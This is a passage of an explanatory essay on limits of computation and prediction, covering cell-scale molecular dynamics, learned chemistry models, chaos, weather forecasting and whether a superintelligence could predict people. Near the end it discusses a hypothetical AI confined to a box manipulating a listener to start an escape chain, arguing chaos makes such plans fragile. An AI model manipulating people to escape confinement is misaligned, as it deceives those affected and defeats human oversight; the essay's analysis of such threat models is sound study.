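Only the second-order echo on a flat grid might meet all three conditions. The essay presents Google's experiment as the first demonstration of such a signal, but the results for rows of qubits are a reason for caution, because they suggest that worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee the third condition. Lewis and colleagues note that, in the worst case, calculating the first-order echo from a starting state of all zeros is as hard as anything a quantum computer can do efficiently, but they say a modified version of their algorithm handles typical circuits on a row, with a proof to follow.

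Factoring products of large random primes probably meets all three. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would then be a physical system whose output classical computers can't predict, but someone would have to build it for that purpose.

### Signals outside the laboratory

The essay gives no example of such a signal in nature, but calls for a search, first in abstract models and then in the real world. It is fairly optimistic about classical AI for chemistry and materials, because these problems often have only a few parameters and the answers usually vary smoothly with them. A program could then learn from some solved cases, perhaps generated by a quantum computer, and extrapolate to the rest. This is less convincing near a phase transition, where a small change in temperature or composition can abruptly change a material's properties. The essay lists such transitions among the hard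 problems.

Bermejo and colleagues describe a second Google experiment, which is the closest link between the echo experiments and natural systems. It used echoes in small systems to interpret nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, from which chemists work out the shapes of molecules. Bermejo and colleagues present this as a route to future applications beyond the reach of classical computers, and do not claim to have achieved one yet.

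Such signals might also be rare in nature, because in a strongly chaotic quantum system that only runs forwards, simple measurements soon settle to values that no longer depend on the system's details. In Google's random circuits they settle to zero, which is easy to predict. The echo brings the details back, but only because the experimenters run the circuit backwards, which doesn't happen in matter left alone. Natural signals that are hard to predict are therefore more likely in the short time before a system settles, such as just after a molecule absorbs light, or in systems that never become fully chaotic.

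## How much computing would a living cell take, and what can trained models save?

To simulate proteins and membranes, biologists treat each atom as a ball with a fixed electric charge and use a simple formula for the forces between the balls, instead of solving the Schrödinger equation. The amount of computation then grows almost in proportion to the number of atoms rather than exponentially. A living cell is still far out of reach because it has too many atoms and they move too fast.

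### Molecular dynamics

This kind of simulation is molecular dynamics, and its formula is a force field. A typical force field treats chemical bonds as springs, adds terms for bending and twisting, and makes unbonded atoms attract or repel each other according to their charges and the distance between them. Chemists choose the strengths of the springs and the sizes of the charges to match quantum calculations and experiments. The program then repeats three operations:

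1. Calculate the force on each atom from the positions of the others.
2. Divide the force by the atom's mass to get its acceleration.
3. Use the acceleration to update the atom's velocity and position a moment later.

That moment is usually about 2 femtoseconds. It has to be much shorter than the fastest vibration in the molecule, or the atoms overshoot and the simulated molecule flies apart. A bond to a hydrogen atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds, and programs often hold these bonds rigid so they can take steps as long as 2 femtoseconds.

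Most force fields use a fixed list of bonds, so bonds can't break or form during the simulation. The simulation can show how a molecule enters an enzyme, but not the reaction that the enzyme speeds up. The estimate below therefore leaves out the chemical reactions that keep a cell alive, and including them would take more computation.

### One bacterium for one hour

A bacterium such as *E. coli* has a volume of about one cubic micrometre and consists mostly of water. That volume of water contains about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ molecules, or 10¹¹ atoms. An hour contains 1.8 × 10¹⁸ steps of 2 femtoseconds, so the simulation takes

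10¹¹ atoms × 1.8 × 10¹⁸ steps = 1.8 × 10²⁹ atom-steps

An atom in water has about 400 others within a nanometre, so 1,000 operations per atom per step is, if anything, a low estimate. At that rate, the total is 1.8 × 10³² operations.

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The simulated hour would take 360,000 times as many. Training runs may have grown since then, but the hour would still take 36,000 times as many operations as a run ten times larger. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 5.7 million years to simulate the hour.

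A bigger computer would help only up to a point. Extra processors can divide the atoms among themselves, but the steps must run in order because each one starts from the positions that the previous one produced. The chip maker Cerebras claims a record of more than 1.1 million steps per second (AIwire, 2024). Even if a machine could sustain that rate for a whole bacterium, simulating one hour would take 52,000 years.

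All this assumes a simple formula for the forces, and calculating them with DFT would take far longer. The earlier band-gap example assumed one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine. A bacterium has about 3.3 × 10¹¹ electrons. Even if the time grew in proportion to the number of electrons, rather than as the cube of that number, the same machine would need more than 6,000 years for a single step.

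### The largest and longest runs

D. E. Shaw Research built the Anton 3 supercomputer specifically for molecular dynamics. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that a 512-node machine simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day. At that speed, simulating one hour for those atoms would take about 100,000 years, and a bacterium has 100,000 times as many atoms.

Other groups have simulated far more atoms for shorter times. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) lists simulations with hundreds of millions of atoms, including one of a virus particle inside an aerosol droplet.

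Researchers who model a whole cell usually choose JCVI-syn3A (Syn3A), a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes. It is about 400 nanometres across and can still grow and divide. Goodsell and Autin (2023), in *Integrative modeling of JCVI-Syn3A nucleoids with a modular approach*, generated atomic models of the entire cell, but these are static structures that don't simulate how the atoms move.

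Stevens and colleagues wanted a model that could move, so they used a coarse-grained force field called Martini, in which one bead stands for up to four heavy atoms and their hydrogens. Fewer particles and smoother forces make a Martini simulation about a thousand times faster than one that tracks every atom. Their model of Syn3A contains about 61,000 soluble proteins, 503 ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) and 1.3 million lipid molecules in its membrane. Including water, the model has 561 million beads, representing more than six billion atoms.

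About 40 percent of the beads are water outside the cell, so the cell itself has roughly 3.5 billion atoms. *Generating Chromosome Geometries in a Minimal Cell From Cryo-Electron Tomograms* puts Syn3A at about a tenth the size of *E. coli*. By that ratio, *E. coli* would have about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ atoms, about a third of the estimate above, so a more careful count would hardly change the conclusion.

Stevens and colleagues could not yet run the model when they published it in January 2023, because the standard software had difficulty with so many particles. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model that is only half as wide as the real cell, to make it easier to compute. But better software would not be enough to follow a whole cell cycle. Martini simulations typically take steps of about 20 femtoseconds, so simulating the 105 minutes that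 Syn3A needs to grow and divide would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 9,000 years at the Cerebras rate.

Martini also fixes in advance the coils and sheets that a protein's chain forms, so the simulation can show a protein moving around but not folding. Stevens and colleagues don't expect this to matter much for how the cell is organized, but they acknowledge that it might affect how proteins interact with each other and with the membrane.

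### A complete cell cycle

Simulating the whole cell cycle required a much coarser model. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) modelled Syn3A copying its DNA, making proteins, running its metabolism, growing and dividing. Their kinetic model treats each chemical reaction as an event that happens at a certain rate, and doesn't calculate how the atoms rearrange. They simulated the chromosome as a set of moving particles. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes a similar model, in which each particle stands for 10 base pairs of DNA, so the full chromosome takes about 54,000 particles.

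According to R&D World's *Scientists simulate the entire life cycle of a minimal cell in 3D*, simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days of computer time, so the simulation ran only about 80 times slower than the cell. One graphics processor (GPU) handled the copying of the DNA and another handled everything else.

In repeated runs, the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. Thornburg and colleagues report that the model also reproduced measured ribosome counts, the distribution of proteins and the lifetimes of the RNA molecules that carry instructions from genes.

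These results are good evidence that the model's processes fit together, but they are not predictions from the laws of physics. For example, images of real cells constrained how the simulated cell grew. The rates are also inputs, and *Virtual cells*, a review of the field, notes that large models of this kind require extensive parameter estimation. To simulate the effect of a new drug, a biologist would have to measure or separately calculate which reactions it slows down, because the program could not derive this from the drug's structure.

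### Learned potentials

Trained models can save computation without dropping detail. They learn from solved examples to approximate an answer instead of doing the full calculation.

A machine-learned interatomic potential takes over the first operation of molecular dynamics, calculating the forces. It takes the element and position of every atom and outputs the total energy and the force on each atom. Most of these potentials assign each atom an energy that depends on its neighbours, then add up these energies. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of atoms, and a potential trained on small systems can be used on larger ones.

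The training examples usually come from DFT. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took billions of core-hours, or more than ten per calculation on average. Meta trained its UMA potentials, introduced in *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025), on half a billion structures covering molecules, materials and catalysts. The medium-sized version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for any one structure, which keeps it fast.

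Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, note that learned potentials match the accuracy of the quantum calculations they learn from with far less computing, but also inherit the errors of those calculations. The OMol25 data come from a functional called ωB97M-V, which has an average error of about 3 kcal/mol on a standard collection of tests. A potential that reproduced it perfectly would have the same error. Kellner and colleagues therefore calibrated a set of potentials against experiments. The calibrated potentials matched the measured density and structure of liquids, which were not used for calibration, as closely as the best available quantum calculations. The disagreement between the potentials also indicated how far to trust a prediction.

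Learned potentials are faster than DFT but slower than a simple force field. *UniFFBench* (2025), which compares them with experimental measurements, reports 0.7 to 2.8 seconds per step. At the faster rate, simulating one microsecond would take about 12 years. Some simulations also failed before finishing. The potentials' raw speeds differed by a factor of 4, but their practical efficiency, which accounts for these failures, differed by a factor of more than 53. Replacing the force field in the bacterium estimate with a learned potential would make the forces more realistic but increase the computation.

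The failures are worst on inputs unlike the training data. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that potentials trained without explicit examples of molecules and surfaces were much less accurate on them than on solid crystals. With such examples added, the potentials described reactions on catalysts significantly better.

Gaps in the training data can also cause errors that standard tests miss. In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to look for physically implausible predictions, test them with simulations that need little computing, and pass the most suspicious ones to human experts. This showed that a widely used potential, MACE-MPA-0, gave some molecules containing oxygen or fluorine a higher energy when they were attached to a surface than when they were separate from it. Comparisons with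 other potentials suggested that the training data caused the error. A chemist who relied on this potential to choose a catalyst could reject a good one because the reacting molecules appeared not to stick to it.

*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) calls learned force fields "practically useful", but says that truly universal ones still require better data, better uncertainty estimates and tougher tests.

### Skala, a learned functional

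A learned functional replaces a smaller part of the calculation. The program still does DFT, and the neural network supplies only the exchange-correlation energy, the term that chemists have to approximate. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a functional from Microsoft with about 385,000 parameters. Skala calculates the exchange-correlation energy from the electron density, the density's steepness and the electrons' kinetic energy at each point on a grid around the molecule.

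Older functionals that need little computing treat each grid point separately. Skala passes information between points around the same atom, which roughly halves its error. More accurate functionals of the older type, called hybrids, capture such effects with an additional calculation on the electrons' orbitals.

Microsoft trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which it calculated with accurate but slow methods based on coupled cluster theory. The table gives average errors in kcal/mol for Skala, a leading hybrid (ωB97M-V) and a fast functional of the older type (r²SCAN).

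| Test | Skala | ωB97M-V | r²SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over 55 sets of tests | 2.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Energy to break a molecule into atoms | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Energy barriers of reactions | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Artificial molecules | 2.6 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| Different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms | 8.2 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| Cases sensitive to self-interaction | 12.7 | 10.8 | 18.2 |

On a GPU, Skala takes at most 30 percent longer to evaluate than r²SCAN, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala. These times cover only the exchange-correlation part of the calculation, so the savings on a complete calculation are smaller.

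Skala's large lead on artificial molecules is less impressive than it looks, because its training data included other molecules of the same kind. Chemists invented these random combinations of atoms as a hard test. Luise and colleagues removed molecules from the training data that matched those in the tests, but similar ones remained. DFT also has an old weakness called self-interaction, in which an electron is partly repelled by its own charge. Skala reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

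A separate test of 200 small molecules shows more directly how accuracy depends on the training data. For the 183 molecules in which one arrangement of the electrons dominates, Skala's average error is 0.92 kcal/mol, within chemical accuracy. The average over all 200 is 1.23 kcal/mol, so the average for the other 17 must be about 4.6. The training data for this kind of energy contained no molecules like those 17, because the coupled cluster methods that produced the data are unreliable for them.

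At first, Skala also predicted the shapes of molecules poorly. Trained only on molecules in their stable shapes and along reaction paths, it did no better than a simple functional. Luise and colleagues then added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules to the training data, and its predictions became as accurate as those of the best hybrid functionals.

Crystals are a harder test for Skala, because it was trained only on atoms and molecules. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, applied it to crystals without retraining. For 13 forms of ice, its average error in the energy that holds the crystal together was 1.16 kilojoules per mole (about 0.3 kcal/mol), compared with an accurate Monte Carlo method. For the band gaps of 15 materials, its average error was 0.43 electronvolts, which is similar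 to that of widely used hybrids but more than a third of silicon's band gap. Skala also bound the atoms too tightly, making the spacing between them systematically too small. It therefore works on some systems quite unlike its training data, but nobody could have known in advance which properties it would get wrong.

### AlphaFold and its successors

Structure predictors calculate neither the forces on atoms nor their motion. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, uses a protein's sequence of amino acids, the units of its chain, and the sequences of related proteins to predict the position of every atom except hydrogen in the folded protein. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure is. The related sequences help because two amino acids that are far apart in the chain but tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

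In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of about one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres), less than the width of an atom. A prediction for a typical protein takes minutes on one GPU. At the million-atom rate given above, Anton 3 would need 100 days to simulate a protein that takes 10 milliseconds to fold, though it would simulate a small protein faster.

AlphaFold 2 was trained mainly on structures that biologists had worked out experimentally over about fifty years, using X-rays and other methods, and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It therefore didn't inherit the errors of a force field or a density functional, but it learned mostly about proteins that people had managed to study.

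For the Syn3A model, Stevens and colleagues had AlphaFold 2 structures for all 452 of the cell's proteins, and their software converted 451 of them into Martini models. But the predictions at the time were for single chains, while ribosomes and many membrane transporters consist of several parts. The team still needed experimental structures for the transporters.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with each other, DNA, RNA, and small molecules such as drugs. In its developers' tests, it placed about three quarters of the small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position. It sometimes produced the mirror image of a molecule, or predicted a definite shape for part of a protein that has none. Boltz-2, from 2025, also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds. Its developers reported that it approached the accuracy of detailed molecular dynamics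 calculations and ran at least a thousand times faster than they do.

None of these programs needs to calculate the forces that hold a drug in place, and a test from 2025 suggests that they don't reliably learn them. Researchers changed the amino acids around a binding site so that a small molecule should no longer fit or stick there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put it in the same place anyway. They may have learned that a certain kind of protein usually has a molecule at that site, but not how the surrounding amino acids hold it there.

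### When learning from data provably works

These successes are empirical, but there is also a theorem about when learning from data works. Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021), in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems*, which appeared in *Science* in 2022, proved that a classical program can efficiently predict properties of ground states after seeing enough examples. The theorem has five conditions:

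- The Hamiltonian depends smoothly on m adjustable numbers, such as the strengths of the interactions between particles.
- The particles occupy a space with a fixed number of dimensions and interact only with others nearby.
- The spectral gap stays above a fixed value for every setting of the numbers. This keeps the material in one phase.
- The property is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles, as magnetization does.
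- The error that has to be small is an average over all the settings, not the error for every one.

To produce an example, someone picks a random setting, prepares the ground state and measures each qubit along one of three axes, chosen at random. One measurement of the whole system per setting is enough. For a new setting, the program averages the recorded results, with weights that depend on how the new setting differs from the old ones. This works because the gap prevents the property from changing abruptly, so a smooth curve fitted to noisy examples comes close to the right answer.

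The number of examples grows as m to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. For any fixed error, this growth is polynomial in m, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of particles. But with 100 adjustable numbers (m = 100) and a power of exactly 1/ε, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of examples from 10,000 to 10²⁰. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this growth without stronger assumptions about the Hamiltonians.

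Later work makes different assumptions. In *Predicting Ground State Properties* (2024), the number of examples needed does not grow with the size of the system, and the guarantees extend to neural networks. *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* (2023) assumes only that the state changes continuously with the settings, so its result also covers systems without a gap.

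Huang and colleagues also proved that a classical program without examples can't match their guarantee unless randomized classical algorithms can solve all NP-complete problems efficiently. The examples help because they contain answers that the program could not have calculated in a reasonable time. They resemble the helpful strings of bits in the class P/poly, and somebody has to supply them by experiment or calculation. Experiments can't supply them if the material never reaches its ground state in the laboratory.

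The condition about averages matters in practice because a program can have a small average error and still be badly wrong for one material in a hundred. Someone looking for an exceptional material, such as a superconductor that works at room temperature, may be interested in one of those cases. The condition about the gap is a problem for molecules like FeMoco, in which several magnetic patterns have almost the same energy.

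The Quantum Frontiers essay suggests that a lack of training data may be the main reason AI can't yet solve the hardest problems in quantum chemistry. It argues that quantum computers may be the only feasible source of that data, because experiments are too difficult, unreliable and slow. Classical calculations would take a lot of computing time. For the standard model of FeMoco, the DMRG calculations behind a single ground-state energy took 2.8 million core-hours. At that rate, a training set of 400,000 energies, the size of Skala's, would take a million cores about 128 years.

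## What would unlimited computing still fail to predict?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Unlimited computing would supply only part of what such an intelligence needs. A computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate any molecule by brute force, and could run even a computationally irreducible process step by step. But it would still need a starting state, which someone would have to measure.

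*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts, argues mainly from chaos theory that some systems can never be measured well enough to predict. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI.

### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An initial error ε becomes, after a time t, roughly

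error = ε × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The error grows tenfold in ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times. To extend a forecast by that long, we need to measure the starting state ten times more precisely, and to extend it by the same amount again, we need another factor of ten.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through the example of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of R = 2 centimetres, and the gaps between disks are L = 5 centimetres wide.

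1. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk.
2. The ball then hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least d/R.
3. A bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R.
4. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least 2dL/R, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold per bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

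The computation stays easy however far ahead we want to look. Each bounce uses up about 0.7 decimal digits of precision, so predicting 100 bounces takes about 70 extra digits. Multiplying two 70-digit numbers by the school method takes about 5,000 steps. Even if every bounce required a hundred multiplications, a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish all 50 million or so steps in a twentieth of a second. The number of digits grows in proportion to the time simulated, so the total work grows roughly as the cube of that time, which is polynomial.

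Predicting 100 bounces would require measuring the ball's position to within 2.5 × 10⁻⁷² metres, which is more than 10³⁶ times smaller than the Planck length.

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |
| Limit set by quantum mechanics for this ball | 22 |
| Planck length | 47 |

Heninger treats 12 bounces as a limit in principle, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out any precision finer than an atom. This is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. Under the principle, a more exact position means a less exact velocity. For an 80-gram ball rolling at one metre per second, the best compromise is a position error of roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which gives the 22 bounces in the table. An atom's width is still a generous estimate of the precision any real launcher could achieve, and the correction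 adds only ten bounces.

Outside forces make prediction even harder. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, reports a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about a box of gas. If we leave out the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe, we can no longer predict the molecules' paths after about 50 collisions, which take about 7 nanoseconds. The error grows this quickly because a molecule in air travels almost 200 times its own diameter between collisions. By the pinball formula, each collision then multiplies an error by several hundred, and 50 collisions multiply it by more than 10¹²⁰. For billiard balls, Berry found that the gravity of people standing near the table is enough to spoil a prediction after six or seven collisions.

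### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than a pinball. In ordinary chaos, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so there is no final limit. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* distinguishes this kind of chaos, described by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1963, from a more radical kind he described in 1969. In a flow with eddies of every size, errors in the smallest eddies spread to larger ones, and small eddies change faster than large ones.

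Suppose an error's last doubling, to the size that makes the forecast useless, takes 5 days, the doubling before that takes 2.5 days, the one before that 1.25 days, and so on. Together the doublings take at most 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days, however small the error was at the start. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows that the forecast horizon is strictly finite if smaller errors grow sufficiently faster than larger ones, and finds this pattern in data from an American forecasting model. According to *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022), the German weather service runs its model with a 2.2-kilometre grid only 27 hours ahead because the fine details become unpredictable so quickly.

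The usual estimate of how far ahead the whole atmosphere can be predicted is about two weeks. It goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later studies with better models put the limit at 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. All these estimates come from models, and nobody has proved that the real atmosphere has such a limit.

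Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged it using GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on decades of past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given date, compared it with what happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Repeating this many times for 732 starting times in 2020 cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by the standard test, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather.

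No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather. Vonich and Hakim presented them as evidence that good enough starting states exist, and therefore that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than two weeks. But the adjusted starting states might instead have compensated for GraphCast's errors. When the team put them into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

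Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the second explanation more likely. They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the ten-day error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got in the same test by adjusting only the starting state. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the starting state has become more accurate. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if these improved both models' forecasts. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states fell from 79 to 31 percent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 percent. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because their method may have overfitted.

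AI weather models are also poor evidence on this question, because they seem to lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. In GraphCast, the difference between two almost identical starting states doubles about once a day, whatever its size. Each tenfold improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by another 3.3 days, indefinitely. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, whose forecasts started out nearly identical at scales of about 400 kilometres and didn't separate as they should have. The test covered a single starting date.

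*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Such data describe a smoother atmosphere than the real one, and AI models trained on them can "forecast" backwards, with useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase the details that a backward calculation needs. The AI model Pangu-Weather has versions that advance the weather by 24 hours or 1 hour per step. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in conventional models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may arise simply because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error.

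The two-week figure therefore still stands, though the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Faster computing has not removed the limit. Chen and colleagues note that trained AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones but are more accurate only up to about ten days ahead.

### What is in the block of silicon?

Chaos makes small gaps in our knowledge grow, but other gaps are large from the beginning. The band-gap calculations described earlier apply to a perfect crystal of silicon, while a real block contains impurities, missing atoms and boundaries between misaligned regions. The laws of physics allow all of these defects but don't determine which ones a particular block contains.

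Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus lowers the electrical resistance of pure silicon by a factor of roughly a million. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so at that concentration it would have 5 × 10¹⁶ phosphorus atoms, and recording which sites they occupy would take about 10¹⁸ bits. A large data centre could store that record, but no instrument can find every phosphorus atom in a block of that size and leave the block intact.

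For most purposes nobody needs the full list. An engineer can measure the block's resistance in seconds and work out the average concentration of phosphorus from it, but no amount of calculation could have replaced the measurement.

A material's properties can also depend on its history. Steel plunged into water is harder and more brittle than the same steel cooled slowly. A simulation can predict either result if it starts from the right temperatures. If nobody recorded how the steel cooled, an analyst has to infer it from traces in the metal, and different histories can leave the same traces. *The Structure of Opacity* calls such questions data-limited. A superintelligence could infer more from the traces than we can, but it couldn't recover information that no longer exists.

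### Quantum measurement

Even the exact quantum state of a system gives only probabilities for what a measurement will show, such as the probability that a radioactive nucleus will decay in the next second.

Chaos can amplify this randomness to everyday scales. Heninger describes a quantum pinball that starts as a small wave packet, the closest thing quantum mechanics has to a ball in a definite place. Each bounce widens the packet as fast as it would separate two classical paths. After enough bounces, the wave covers the whole table. A perfect quantum simulation would then give only a probability for each part of the table, even though a player who looks will find the ball in one place.

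Learning an unknown state is also impossible in general, because nobody can copy it. A machine that turned |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩ would turn (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, because the Schrödinger equation acts on each part of a superposition separately. That is an entangled pair, whereas two copies would have amplitude 1/2 for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11.

An experimenter with a single copy of a quantum state gets only one measurement, which reveals far too little to determine the state. A laboratory that can prepare the same state repeatedly can learn more, but a complete description of a general state of n qubits takes 4ⁿ − 1 numbers, or about 10³⁰ for 50 qubits. A particular leaf or brain exists only once, so nobody can read out its full quantum state, however long they take.

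This limit is rarely a problem for chemistry, because chemists rarely need to know the exact state of a single molecule. An experiment on a flask of 10²⁰ molecules measures averages, and the probabilities are enough to predict those. The limit matters when a single random event has large consequences, as when one mutation in one cell starts a cancer.

### People

If a woman rolls dice to choose a six-digit combination for a safe, memorizes it and tells nobody, a computer programmed with all of physics and given everything she has ever written has one chance in a million of opening the safe on the first try. The combination is stored in her brain, and nobody has measured it. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains more than a hundred million connections between neurons, and no scanner can map them in a living person.

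People have habits, so most of what they do is easier to guess than a random number. But their behaviour also depends on what happened to them that morning, so a simulation would need data on their surroundings. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. *The Structure of Opacity* points out that a market forecast can move the market and a political forecast can change turnout.

Heninger and Johnson add that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. It is an open question whether this makes the whole brain unpredictable, but they think it probably does for some important aspects of behaviour. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They also suggest that chaos could make a brain much harder to emulate, because a simplified model of a neuron might not be good enough.

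A LessWrong reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that this last argument conflates predicting a person's thoughts with building a machine that thinks as well as a person. Predicting exactly what one person will think in a few days may well be impossible, but building such a machine doesn't require it. If chaos in the brain has no predictable useful effect beyond supplying randomness, a random-number generator could replace it. Another reply objects that people are easy to manipulate and that con artists do so without simulating anyone's brain.

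AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story more vulnerable to the argument. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to understand. For such a plan to work, the AI would have to predict every later step before it speaks, with no chance to make corrections. It would need to know the state of many brains it has never observed, and small errors about each one could grow.

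### Averages that chaos leaves alone

Air pressure is easy to predict even though nobody can follow one molecule for more than a few nanoseconds, and random quantum events average out in the same way. If a radioactive sample is expected to produce 10¹² decays in an hour, the actual number will typically differ from that by about a million, or one part in a million.

The molecular dynamics simulations in the previous section rely on this. The motion of a protein in water is chaotic, so two simulations that start almost identically no longer match atom by atom after some tens of picoseconds. Biologists still get useful answers because they ask how tightly a drug binds on average, or which shapes the protein spends most of its time in, rather than where a particular water molecule will be.

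Heninger and Johnson accept that statistics of this kind are often predictable, but give two exceptions. In some systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. In others, they depend on how the system started. For example, climate models suggest that the same planet, with the same sunlight, could be either covered in ice or mostly free of it, with different averages in each case. Even then, some patterns can remain predictable, such as how a fluid's energy is divided between large and small eddies.

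### Control with short forecasts

Heninger concludes from the pinball calculation that if players can't predict what will happen, they can't plan a strategy that works consistently, so their skill has a ceiling. Many readers rejected this conclusion. But he also observes that professional players do very well. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that bring it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the table.

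One reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong argues that this observation defeats the conclusion, because skilled players control the game so that they don't need long forecasts. A later review on the same page accepts the mathematics but rejects the inference, and quotes a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

Control is much easier than prediction because a controller can correct errors while they are still small. In the pinball example, suppose a camera can locate the ball to within 0.1 millimetres. Without any correction, the predicted position is off by more than 6 centimetres after four bounces. But if a magnet under the table can correct the path after every bounce, the error grows only to 0.5 millimetres before the magnet brings it back to 0.1. The controller needs to predict only one bounce ahead to keep the ball on a planned route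 indefinitely.

The same reply gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems confine a turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. It adds that speed, accuracy and force can substitute for one another, so a fast controller can work with rough predictions and weak pushes. Sensitivity can even help, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect in a chaotic system.

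These replies are right that unpredictability doesn't set a general limit on what an intelligent agent can achieve, but they don't show that simulation can predict such systems. Feedback works because the camera takes a new measurement after every bounce, which replaces one impossibly precise measurement with many ordinary ones. A controller that loses contact with the system soon loses control of it, as a commenter on the omniscience post notes. According to another comment there, other agents can cancel a small intervention if they respond quickly enough, even if they are much less intelligent than whoever made it.

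### Systems that damp errors

Many systems are not chaotic. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so a very rough measurement is enough to predict its final position. Errors shrink because friction removes the differences between starting states.

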